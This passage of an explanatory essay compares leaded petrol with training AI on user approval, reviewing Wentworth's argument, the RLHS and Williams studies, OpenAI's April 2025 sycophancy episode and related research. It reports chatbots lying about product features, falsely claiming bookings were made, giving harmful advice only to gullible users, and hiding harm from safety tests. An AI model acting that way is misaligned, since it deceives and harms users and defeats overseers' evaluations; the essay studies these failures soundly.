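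*Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* identifies this 1979 study as the first convincing evidence of lower IQ at fairly low lead exposure. The study came 56 years after leaded petrol went on sale. The US Environmental Protection Agency had already proposed the first health-based limit on lead in petrol in February 1972. It relied mainly on evidence that lead disturbs the production of a component of blood, which the agency took as an early sign of worse damage. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, a first-hand account, reports that few published studies supported the proposal and that the agency did not think the law required irrefutable evidence.

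Carmakers also needed unleaded fuel, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean a car's exhaust. Type Investigations (2000) dates the end of lead in American motor fuel to 1986 and gives both health and catalytic converters as reasons. So the phase-out did not depend on proof that lead lowered intelligence, and it might well have taken longer if lead had not damaged the converters.

Needleman reports that the average lead level in American children's blood fell from 15 µg/dl in 1978 to 3.6 about two decades later. After Shanghai began phasing out leaded petrol in 1997, the share of children there with more than 10 µg/dl fell from 57.8% to 25.7% in a year, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*. Removing the lead gave researchers a population with much lower lead levels to observe, which Kehoe's studies had lacked.

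*Childhood Lead-Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At-Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that childhood exposure to leaded petrol lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a combined total of about 824 million points. The estimate is calculated from past lead levels, since nobody can test the same people without their exposure. The average loss is about 2.5 points per person, too little for anyone to notice in themselves or their child.

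### Wentworth's argument about trial and error

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth uses leaded petrol in an argument about advanced AI. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks that if this also works for AI, humanity will probably survive, so people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should study how trial and error can fail.

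Testing can miss a harm that takes too long to appear. Wentworth points out that no laboratory test of leaded petrol could have revealed its harm. A test would have had to run for decades on a large population, which is what happened when the fuel went on general sale.

He is right about the 1926 inquiry, but the nature of the harm explains only part of the delay. Leaving the follow-up to the company that sold the additive also contributed. Henderson had described the danger in advance, and the committee had asked for the long study that was needed. Intelligence tests for children already existed in the 1920s, so an independent group with enough money might have found the harm decades before 1979.

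Trial and error can also fail because nobody asks the right question. Wentworth imagines someone asking a future AI to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The generator works exactly as advertised, and its owner shares the plans online. He never thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, because running the generator gives him no reason to. If he had asked, the AI would have told him that it could.

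Wentworth argues that asking the AI which questions matter isn't enough, because people must still be able to judge its answers. He describes a medieval lord watching a stranger make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. If one adviser tells the lord that the powder will explode and another says that the ceremony lets people see distant places, the lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell who is right. The senators who heard Kehoe and Patterson in 1966 faced a milder version of this problem. Kehoe told them that he had more experience in the field than anyone else alive. The subcommittee's chairman, Edmund Muskie, still drew out contradictions between the two men, for example over whether lead in Cincinnati's air was rising or falling.

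Wentworth connects RLHF most closely with a failure in which training removes the signs of a problem but not the problem itself. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers can do this by fixing the faults or by stopping the program from reporting them. If they hide the faults, the dashboard improves while unseen faults build up and customers get a worse product. Wentworth thinks RLHF works like this pay scheme, and he mentions a system that learned to hold its hand in front of a ball so that it seemed to be grasping the ball.

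Wentworth also quotes Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, on what Christiano calls "getting what you measure". Suppose somebody wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works, because they soon find out how he votes. Trial and error works less well for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Christiano draws the same contrast between other pairs, such as reducing reported crime and preventing crime, or making someone feel less uncertain and increasing what they know.

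He worries that trial and error will make people much better at the easily measured half of each pair, and that gains in that half will then no longer go with gains in the other. People can fix their measures for a while, but he expects this to become too hard as the world grows more complicated. With petrol, engine knock was easy to measure and the development of children's minds was hard to measure. Likewise, the analyst's queries are easy to measure and her skill is hard to measure.

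### Does trial and error fail outright or by degrees?

One reader who replied to the post objects that Wentworth divides the future into worlds where trial and error works and worlds where it fails. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, so it could make trial and error work better, though not perfectly. If safety requires trial and error to work only well enough, RLHF might improve it enough to make the difference. Assuming from the start that trial and error has failed rules out this possibility.

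An example shows why both men have a point. Suppose a model has 100 faults and its raters can see 90 of them. If training fixes 70 of those 90 and hides the other 20, then 30 faults remain. The model is much better than before, as the objection predicts. But the same raters will now find nothing wrong with it, and they can't tell whether the remaining 30 faults are trivial or disastrous.

Wentworth replies that where trial and error is enough, companies will do it without help from safety researchers, because customers complain and engineers fix the problems they can see. Extra research on RLHF would matter only if ordinary commercial feedback fell just short of what was needed, which he considers very unlikely. He also thinks trial and error will almost certainly fail to make human-level AI safe.

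The reader sees more intermediate possibilities. RLHF might work only because researchers studied it in advance, or its early failures might lead them to better methods. He adds that Christiano, whom Wentworth quotes in support, considers the measurement problem far less likely to be fatal than Wentworth does.

The history of lead supports Wentworth's doubts about commercial feedback. Drivers' satisfaction with their engines could never have revealed what the fuel did to children, however many customers were surveyed. Researchers needed a different kind of measurement, which came from Patterson's clean laboratory and from children's teeth. But the harm grew with every year of exposure, so finding it ten years earlier would have spared many children, even without preventing it entirely. Another reply to the post argues that trial and error may eventually reach a solution but is dangerous when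 there is a deadline. With lead, people did correct the mistake, after about sixty years. Slow harms to skill are probably more like this than like the extinction Wentworth has in mind, so partial and late detection would still help a good deal.

### Where the analogy breaks

Chemists chose tetraethyl lead because it stopped engine knock, not because a panel of doctors had preferred it to thousands of other additives. It affected children the same way whether or not doctors were looking for the effect, so a better study would have revealed it.

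Unlike leaded petrol, a model trained with RLHF changes in response to its judges, so their approval of the finished model is weaker evidence of safety than approval of the petrol was.

Lead could not change its behaviour when tested, but the industry could influence what researchers saw. By Patterson's account, visitors from the Ethyl Corporation offered him research money for results that would favour them. He refused, and the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute later let his contracts lapse. In that respect, the software executive's dashboard is quite a good analogy for the history of leaded petrol.

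The analyst's lost skill is more like the harm from lead than like the suppressed error messages, because it never showed in her queries and training did not have to hide it. Training could begin to hide it if her company measured her skill and then trained the assistant to raise the score. The assistant might learn to coach her on the test questions, which would raise her score without making her better at writing queries.

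In another way, her loss is easier to discover than the effect of lead, because she can close the assistant and write a query by herself. Nobody in an American city in 1965 could remove the lead from their body for a day to find out how well they would think without it. She will learn little from the result, though, unless somebody recorded how well she wrote queries before she had the assistant.

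## Chatbots trained on immediate ratings

Experiments with small chatbots show that training on users' approval can go badly wrong. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, and compared ratings that shoppers gave as soon as the conversation ended with *hindsight feedback*, which they gave after seeing what followed from the advice. A language model simulated what followed, so the method is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

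### The simulated shop

Each shopper needed a product with one particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shop offered three products, and the shopper could buy one or leave. Liang and colleagues described each product by a price and eight features, each listed as present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot could read these descriptions, but the shoppers had to ask it about the features, and in some versions they couldn't see the prices either.

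The version Liang and colleagues published in 2026 adds two settings. In one, a chatbot recommends restaurants, which differ in things like the freshness of the pasta and the wine list. In the other, it advises people on online courses, which may or may not offer a certificate or mentoring.

Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, simulated all the shoppers during training. It talked to the chatbots and decided whether to buy. As in ordinary RLHF, it gave feedback by comparison, visiting two shops and picking the one with the better service. The chatbots were two much smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each learned from 10,000 comparisons, and the researchers tested it on 1,200 new scenarios.

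They measured satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5, which they then rescaled to run from −1 to 1. They also calculated a *true utility* $U$ from what the shopper needed and bought:

- $U = 0$ if the shopper buys nothing.
- $U = -1$ if the product lacks the feature.
- $U = 1$ if the product has the feature and the shopper doesn't mind the price.
- If the shopper also wants the lowest price, $U$ is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

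Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K and none of the three available has it. An honest chatbot tells her so and she buys nothing, so $U = 0$, and she may well be disappointed. A dishonest chatbot tells her that television A has 8K. She happily buys it and rates the service 5 out of 5, but $U = -1$, because the television lacks 8K, which she will discover only when she plugs it in. Training on ratings given at the end of the conversation therefore favours the false claim.

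*RLHS* reproduces a conversation in which a chatbot trained on immediate feedback told a shopper that two of three televisions had 8K, when none did. A chatbot trained with hindsight said that none had it.

### Higher ratings and worse purchases

As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose steadily and true utility fell below zero. When shoppers judged with hindsight, both rose.

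The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B under two training methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) follows the usual steps of RLHF. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. With partial hindsight, the shopper received limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchase had the feature. With full hindsight, the shopper had all the information, including facts about the other products.

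| Method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Full hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Full hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |

A satisfaction of 0.97 is about 4.9 on the original scale. Yet an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of shoppers bought something without the feature they needed, because that is the only outcome with negative utility. The chatbots' typical fault is to invent or exaggerate good points and leave out or play down bad ones, which Liang and colleagues call *positive illusion*.

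PPO reduced utility significantly more than DPO did. With PPO, the chatbot produces new answers during training and learns which ones score well, whereas DPO uses only comparisons already collected. PPO therefore gives the chatbot more chances to find claims that please raters. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that optimising a proxy harder can do more harm, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

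The damage also spread to tasks unlike the advice the chatbots had been trained to give, though the changes were small. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise invented information. After training on immediate feedback, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% on question answering and from 58% to 51% on summaries. After training with hindsight instead, it was 58% and 60%. On TrustLLM, another collection of tests, the model's answers shifted with the user's preferences slightly more after training on immediate feedback (70.0%, against 68.5% before) and slightly less after training with hindsight (66.7%).

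### Tests with people

Simulated shoppers might be easier to fool than people, so Liang and colleagues recruited 200 Americans online. Each person went through one shopping scenario with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight. The researchers told participants which feature they needed, and participants could ask about it and the price before deciding whether to buy. They rated the service, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

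| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost identical first ratings, so a company that looked only at customer satisfaction when testing them would have found no reason to prefer the honest one. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, a person's first rating had no significant correlation with how well the purchase turned out. Across the study's ten scenarios, that chatbot gave false information in 80% and the honest one in none.

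The study is good evidence that people fall for these answers in the moment. It is weaker evidence of how they behave with their own money, because participants were shopping for an assigned feature in a task that took about five minutes. They rated the dishonest chatbot 3.74, lower than the nearly 5 that simulated shoppers gave the Llama-2 versions.

Liang and colleagues also checked the simulated shopper directly by showing 30 people each of ten pairs of conversations and asking which shop was better. The majority agreed with the simulated shopper on all ten pairs, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten pairs is a small sample, though. A simulated shopper that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still match it on all ten about once in eighteen attempts.

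### Foresight and hindsight

When shoppers rate advice before acting on it, they have to predict how things will turn out, and the advice has just shaped that prediction. They can't see the outcome because it hasn't happened yet, whereas Lang and colleagues' hidden error messages concern past events that the user can't see.

Let $z$ be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation, including what she believes about the products, and let $s$ be the true state of the world, including which televisions have 8K. Let $EU(s,z)$ be the utility she can expect if the world is in state $s$ and she acts as someone in state of mind $z$ would. Her *foresight value* is

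$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[EU(s,z)],$$

where $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is her own belief about the world. The *expected hindsight value* is

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^{W}}\,[EU(s,z)],$$

where $P^W$ is a simulator's estimate of the world, made without reading the conversation. In the first formula her state of mind affects both what she does and how well she expects it to go. In the second it affects only what she does.

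Suppose the false claim makes the shopper 90% sure that television A has 8K. The dishonest chatbot's foresight value is then $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$, compared with 0 for the honest chatbot that sent her away. Under the usual formula for turning scores into preferences, she prefers the dishonest chatbot 69% of the time. If she judges after learning the truth, the values are −1 for the dishonest chatbot and 0 for the honest one, and she prefers the dishonest one only 27% of the time. The dishonest chatbot can raise its foresight value by being more convincing, but this doesn't change its hindsight value.

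Developers can't easily make thousands of people buy the wrong television to collect honest ratings, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome. Suppose the simulator reports the opposite of the truth 20% of the time, whatever the chatbot said. The false claim then earns an average of $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 1 = -0.6$, which is still worse than 0. The errors weaken the signal, but the chatbot can't increase them by being more persuasive. It could if the simulator treated the chatbot's claims as true, because those claims could then mislead the simulator along with the shopper.

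In one test, Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the small chatbot's own underlying model. The simulated outcomes were less accurate, but the chatbot trained with PPO still reached a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 using the larger simulator and −0.71 using immediate feedback.

However, training can teach a chatbot to exploit errors already in the simulator, just as it can teach a chatbot to give answers that a reward model overvalues. If the simulator wrongly treats every television over $1,500 as having 8K, steering shoppers to expensive televisions will earn good simulated outcomes, even though the chatbot can't create the error itself. The rater also still takes the conversation into account, so a charming chatbot might be rated less harshly for a bad purchase.

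### Harm to a small share of users

The shop chatbots misled shoppers in general. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that training produced models that treated most users well and harmed only a few.

Williams and colleagues trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings. In one, users discuss personal problems with a chatbot that acts as a therapist. In another, the chatbot tries to make bookings with a tool that returns an error the user can't see. In the third, users ask whether they should try something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth, they ask political questions.

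Most of the experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training and almost always behaved well. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers collected conversations and trained the chatbot towards the highest-rated ones and away from the lowest-rated ones. They then repeated the process with the updated chatbot. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

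The booking chatbot resembles Lang and colleagues' assistant that hides error messages. It learned to tell users it had made bookings when it hadn't, because users who heard about an error tended to give the chatbot low ratings. Sometimes it questioned whether the trip was a good idea so that the user would stop asking for a booking. At other times it carried on as if nothing had failed.

All the users in these first experiments gave feedback that the chatbot could exploit. This is realistic for bookings, since nobody can see the error, but less so for therapy, where many people would prefer honest advice. So Williams and colleagues split the therapy users into a group that would reward encouragement for harmful behaviour and a group that would not. The chatbot received notes about the user before each conversation, much as an assistant with a memory feature does, and these notes contained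 clues to the user's group.

Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them and gave harmful advice only to them. In test conversations, two users described a problem with anger in the same words, but the notes listed one as independent and the other as gullible. The chatbot offered to help the first user look for the causes of his anger, and told the second that his staff and family were at fault.

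This pattern gets the highest total rating, because honest advice would lower ratings from the 2% and harmful advice would lower ratings from everyone else. In other experiments with equal numbers of the two kinds of user, the chatbot learned similar behaviour, telling users apart by arbitrary traits or subtle differences in their first messages. It could also wait for the second message to tell them apart, though in some of these versions it made slightly more mistakes.

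A chatbot can learn to give harmful advice without planning to deceive anyone. When Williams and colleagues had the trained chatbots write out private reasoning before answering, some passages looked like deliberate manipulation, but more often the reasoning contained arguments that the harmful advice was right.

Paid raters offer some protection against this kind of targeting, because a model usually has no information about which rater will judge it. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general, but not ones tailored to a particular person. A model with a long memory of its user has much more information for tailoring them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports training models on individual preferences but warns that such a model could gradually shift what a user wants. A user whose preferences had shifted in this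 way might sincerely approve of every answer because of the model's influence, so their approval would not show that the answers were good.

### Averages and safety tests

A company that watched average ratings would see them rise throughout Williams and colleagues' training. Even an accurate measure of benefit could mislead the company if it looked only at the average. Suppose an update makes 98% of users better off by 0.05 on some scale and 2% worse off by 1. The average change is $0.98 \times 0.05 - 0.02 \times 1 = +0.029$, so the update looks like a small improvement.

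Inspecting conversations helps only if the inspector reads enough of the right ones. If the chatbot harms all of the gullible 2% of users and nobody else, a random sample of 100 users will contain two of them on average, but 13% of such samples will contain none. Standard safety tests may do worse, because their questions don't include notes describing a gullible user and so never trigger the harmful behaviour, however many are asked.

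Williams and colleagues ran one public test for toxic language and two for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. The chatbot that harmed 2% of its users scored about as well on these tests as the original model.

Adding safety training barely reduced the harm to therapy users, even when examples of harmless behaviour made up 75% of the training data. But it did improve the test scores, which made the harm harder to detect. On one sycophancy test, where lower is better, the therapy chatbot with this extra training scored 0.06, compared with 0.14 for the original model, even though the therapy chatbot was more harmful.

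They also had another model filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, since a reader who isn't the user can easily see that a therapist shouldn't encourage drug use. But the therapy chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Such discouragement is harder for anyone to notice, because doubts about a trip are often reasonable.

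Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting outputs from the conversations used in training, which contain the clues that trigger the behaviour. Usually only the developer can do this, because outsiders don't have the data.

The same problem can hide a loss of skill, even if the assistant treats everyone alike. Suppose the insurance firm's assistant writes queries for trainees and for senior analysts, who already know how to write them. The seniors might lose almost no skill while the trainees never learn. If only one analyst in fifty is a trainee, the firm's average skill would hardly change. To find the loss, someone would have to suspect that the assistant affected trainees differently and report their results separately.

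These experiments show what a training signal can reward, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in products. The chatbots were small, and far larger models might learn subtler tricks or resist the obvious ones. Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and they trained mostly on one or two turns of conversation because training on longer ones was unstable. They argue, fairly, that the result matters even if the simulated users resemble only a small minority of real ones, but nobody knows how large that minority is. Wen and colleagues' finding that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to real raters gives the concern some support. The risk also extends to products, since OpenAI trained a ChatGPT update partly on users' ratings in 2025.

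### Where hindsight falls short

Hindsight works well in the shop because the buyer soon finds out whether the television has 8K, but it works less well when any part of the outcome stays hidden.

Liang and colleagues report a failure of this kind. A shopper wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Model A has them for $950, model B has them for $770, and the description of model C doesn't mention them. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight told the shopper that A was the only suitable one. She bought it, and it did have adjustable racks. By the formula above, the true utility is $770/950 = 0.81$, but a shopper who learns only about the dishwasher she bought will think the advice was perfect. Full hindsight would have revealed model B, because the designers had put the other products into the simulation.

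Ratings given after users have seen the first effects of a chatbot's advice can also come too soon to reflect its harms. In Williams and colleagues' study, users who asked whether to try something harmful and went ahead had a pleasant experience at first, then rated the chatbot's later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to encourage more users to go ahead by leaving out the risks.

A result by Liang and colleagues shows how long the wait might need to be. Suppose hindsight covers $N$ steps after the conversation, and each step counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1. Hindsight then misses at most $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the largest possible difference between two chatbots. This shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, so long enough hindsight gives nearly the right answer. But if each step is a day and $\gamma = 0.999$, so that a benefit a year from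 now counts for about 69% as much as one today, a month of hindsight could still miss up to 97% of that largest difference. Guaranteeing that it misses less than 5% would take more than eight years. These figures are for the worst case. Most of what matters about a television comes out within days, but the loss of a skill is much closer to the worst case.

Suppose the analyst's assistant were trained with hindsight. The assistant would write a query, the simulator would run it, and the analyst would learn that the figures were right and her report went out on time. She would approve, with good reason, but the outcome she saw would not include her own ability to write queries, because nobody included it in the simulation. The shop example has the same gap. Its formula gives an honest sale the highest score even if the shopper never learns to read a specification sheet.

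The designers could add the analyst's skill to the simulation, but then the simulator would have to predict how that skill changes. A language model could produce a plausible story about an analyst who relies on an assistant for a year, but checking its accuracy would require evidence from real analysts tested without the assistant. The simulator would also have to compare a year with one assistant to a year with another, because the skill lost in a single conversation is too small to detect.

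Another weakness of real hindsight is that it relies on a person who can recognise a bad outcome. A television buyer can see that the picture isn't 8K even if she knows little about televisions, but the analyst has to notice that some customers appear twice in a table of claims because of a faulty join. If she has lost the skill to spot this, she'll see the outcome and still rate the query highly.

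## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and the appeal of flattering advice

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on whether users liked the model's replies. Williams and colleagues had done roughly the same with simulated users. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 2 May OpenAI published a longer post-mortem on how the model had got through the company's reviews.

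### Several small changes at once

OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small adjustments to training separately and then combining them. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the post-mortem, was surprised that this was new, since OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years.

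Each change had looked beneficial alone. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift toward it. The company had also seen ChatGPT's memory of users make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

A small calculation shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose a blunt reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the flattering reply wins when

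$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w,$$

that is, when $w$ is above one third. Now suppose $w$ starts at 0.20 and each of three changes adds 0.05. Any one of them leaves the blunt reply ahead, and so do any two. All three bring $w$ to 0.35, and training starts to favour the flattering reply. The numbers are invented, but they show why a team that tested each change separately could find nothing wrong.

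### What the reviews could register

OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways before releasing it to everyone.

| Review | What it could register | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test sets | Skill at mathematics, coding and chat, and some aspects of personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help given to malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
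| Expert testers | Anything a tester noticed while talking to the model | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although the company discourages it in its written specification for its models. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made this work part of its release process.

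The A/B test was the only one of the four tests that involved ordinary users. It measured the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to train the update, so its positive result was weak evidence that the model was good for anyone.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Several said that OpenAI had tested a handful of candidate versions on users, and that one called HH stood out because people preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

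The two accounts differ slightly on what the testers said. OpenAI writes that no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, some of the staff had identified the problem before the release but had no measurement of it to compare with the ratings.

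The model had good test results, but some experts had a bad feeling about it, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back. It launched the model, mainly because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

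### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its two statements OpenAI promised to:

- treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good;
- give testers' impressions more weight in the decision;
- add sycophancy to its release tests, and improve its other tests and A/B experiments;
- try an early "alpha" phase with users who volunteer to give direct feedback;
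- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations;
- give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it uses their feedback;
- let users choose among several default personalities.

OpenAI trained GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, partly by scoring its replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward. This directly addresses the fault that the April reviews missed. But the score is a proxy for sycophancy, so a model can still learn forms of flattery that the scorer doesn't recognise.

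In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health. After working with more than 170 mental health experts, it reported 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. These tests measure what the model writes, as do the later ones for GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of OpenAI's safety report on a model from April 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the report's mental health measures only cover whether a reply broke the company's policy, and not whether it helps or harms the user, which he thinks matters most. OpenAI states in that report that its results come from offline tests unless otherwise noted.

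Outsiders have a harder time checking whether a tester's doubts can now stop a launch, or how much long-term satisfaction counts in training, because both depend on decisions inside the company. Measuring long-term satisfaction would probably help detect flattery that people grow tired of, but it would be much less useful for detecting the loss of a skill that people don't notice losing.

Users did get their choice of personalities, partly because some disliked the safer model, GPT-5. They found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. A company under that pressure has a reason to bring back some of the warmth, so it would help to know whether the warmth does any damage.

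### Advice that takes the user's side

OpenAI's A/B test measured whether people liked the update, but not how it affected them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both whether people liked AI advice about quarrels and how it affected them.

The researchers first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They gave these posts to 11 models from several companies, and on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. In an example that The Decoder reproduces, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish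 home, but GPT-4o praised the poster for intending to clean up.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either defended them or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, one version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

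The table compares the averages for flattering replies with those for disapproving ones in the first imagined-dispute experiment and in the live chats.

| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
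| Trust in the model's morality | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so the differences come from the replies and not from the kind of person who seeks out flattery. In this setting, flattery raises people's approval of the replies and makes them less willing to apologise. Training a model on these ratings would make it more flattering. The experiments compare group averages, so they don't show whether the people misled most by the flattering version gave it the highest ratings.

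Part of the gap may come from the disapproving chatbot lowering people's belief that they were right. In the live chats, that belief averaged roughly 4.2 out of 7 with the disapproving version and 5.2 with the flattering one. If a neutral adviser would have left people at 4.7, half of the difference came from disapproval. The researchers had no neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

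The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts for the live chats, and nobody had judged who was at fault, so some participants may well have been in the right and had no need to apologise. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm, because the forum had found the author at fault. Participants who imagined these disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones.

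People did not seem to notice the bias, since they described the flattering chatbot as fair or objective about as often as the disapproving one. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who thought an AI had written it trusted the reply less, but it swayed them just as much. Labeling chatbots as AI would therefore probably not protect users.

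All of this happened in one sitting, and nobody checked whether participants later became worse at judging their quarrels without the chatbot. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to participants' stated intention to use the chatbot again.

### How users rated Claude conversations

Anthropic looked for similar effects in ordinary use of its assistant, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 to find those that could lead people to hold false beliefs, hand their moral judgements over to the AI, or act in ways that didn't reflect their own values. The paper calls this *disempowerment potential* because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

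One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves. Over 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's grade. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" grade counts as agreeing with a "severe" one.

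Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a typical case, Claude confirmed over dozens of exchanges that relatives or government agencies were persecuting the user. But at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software development.

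Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation.

Where the researchers found signs that harm had actually happened, the ratings depended on the kind of harm. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average, but people who had acted against their values, for instance by sending a partner a message Claude had written and then feeling that it "wasn't me", gave far fewer.

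This fits the idea that approval drops only when people recognise the harm. The evidence is less independent than it seems, though, because the researchers often identified the second group by their expressions of regret, and such people are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The finding about false beliefs doesn't have that problem, since people who think Claude has uncovered a conspiracy against them have good reason to be grateful.

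Unlike the results on quarrels, these are correlations. Sharma and colleagues don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who ask Claude about their relationships may be more appreciative, although the pattern held within each subject area. Only some users give ratings, and the mix of those who do may have changed over time. Moderate and severe cases became more common among the rated conversations, especially from about June 2025, and the researchers can't tell whether this was because of changes in the models, the users or who chose to give ratings.

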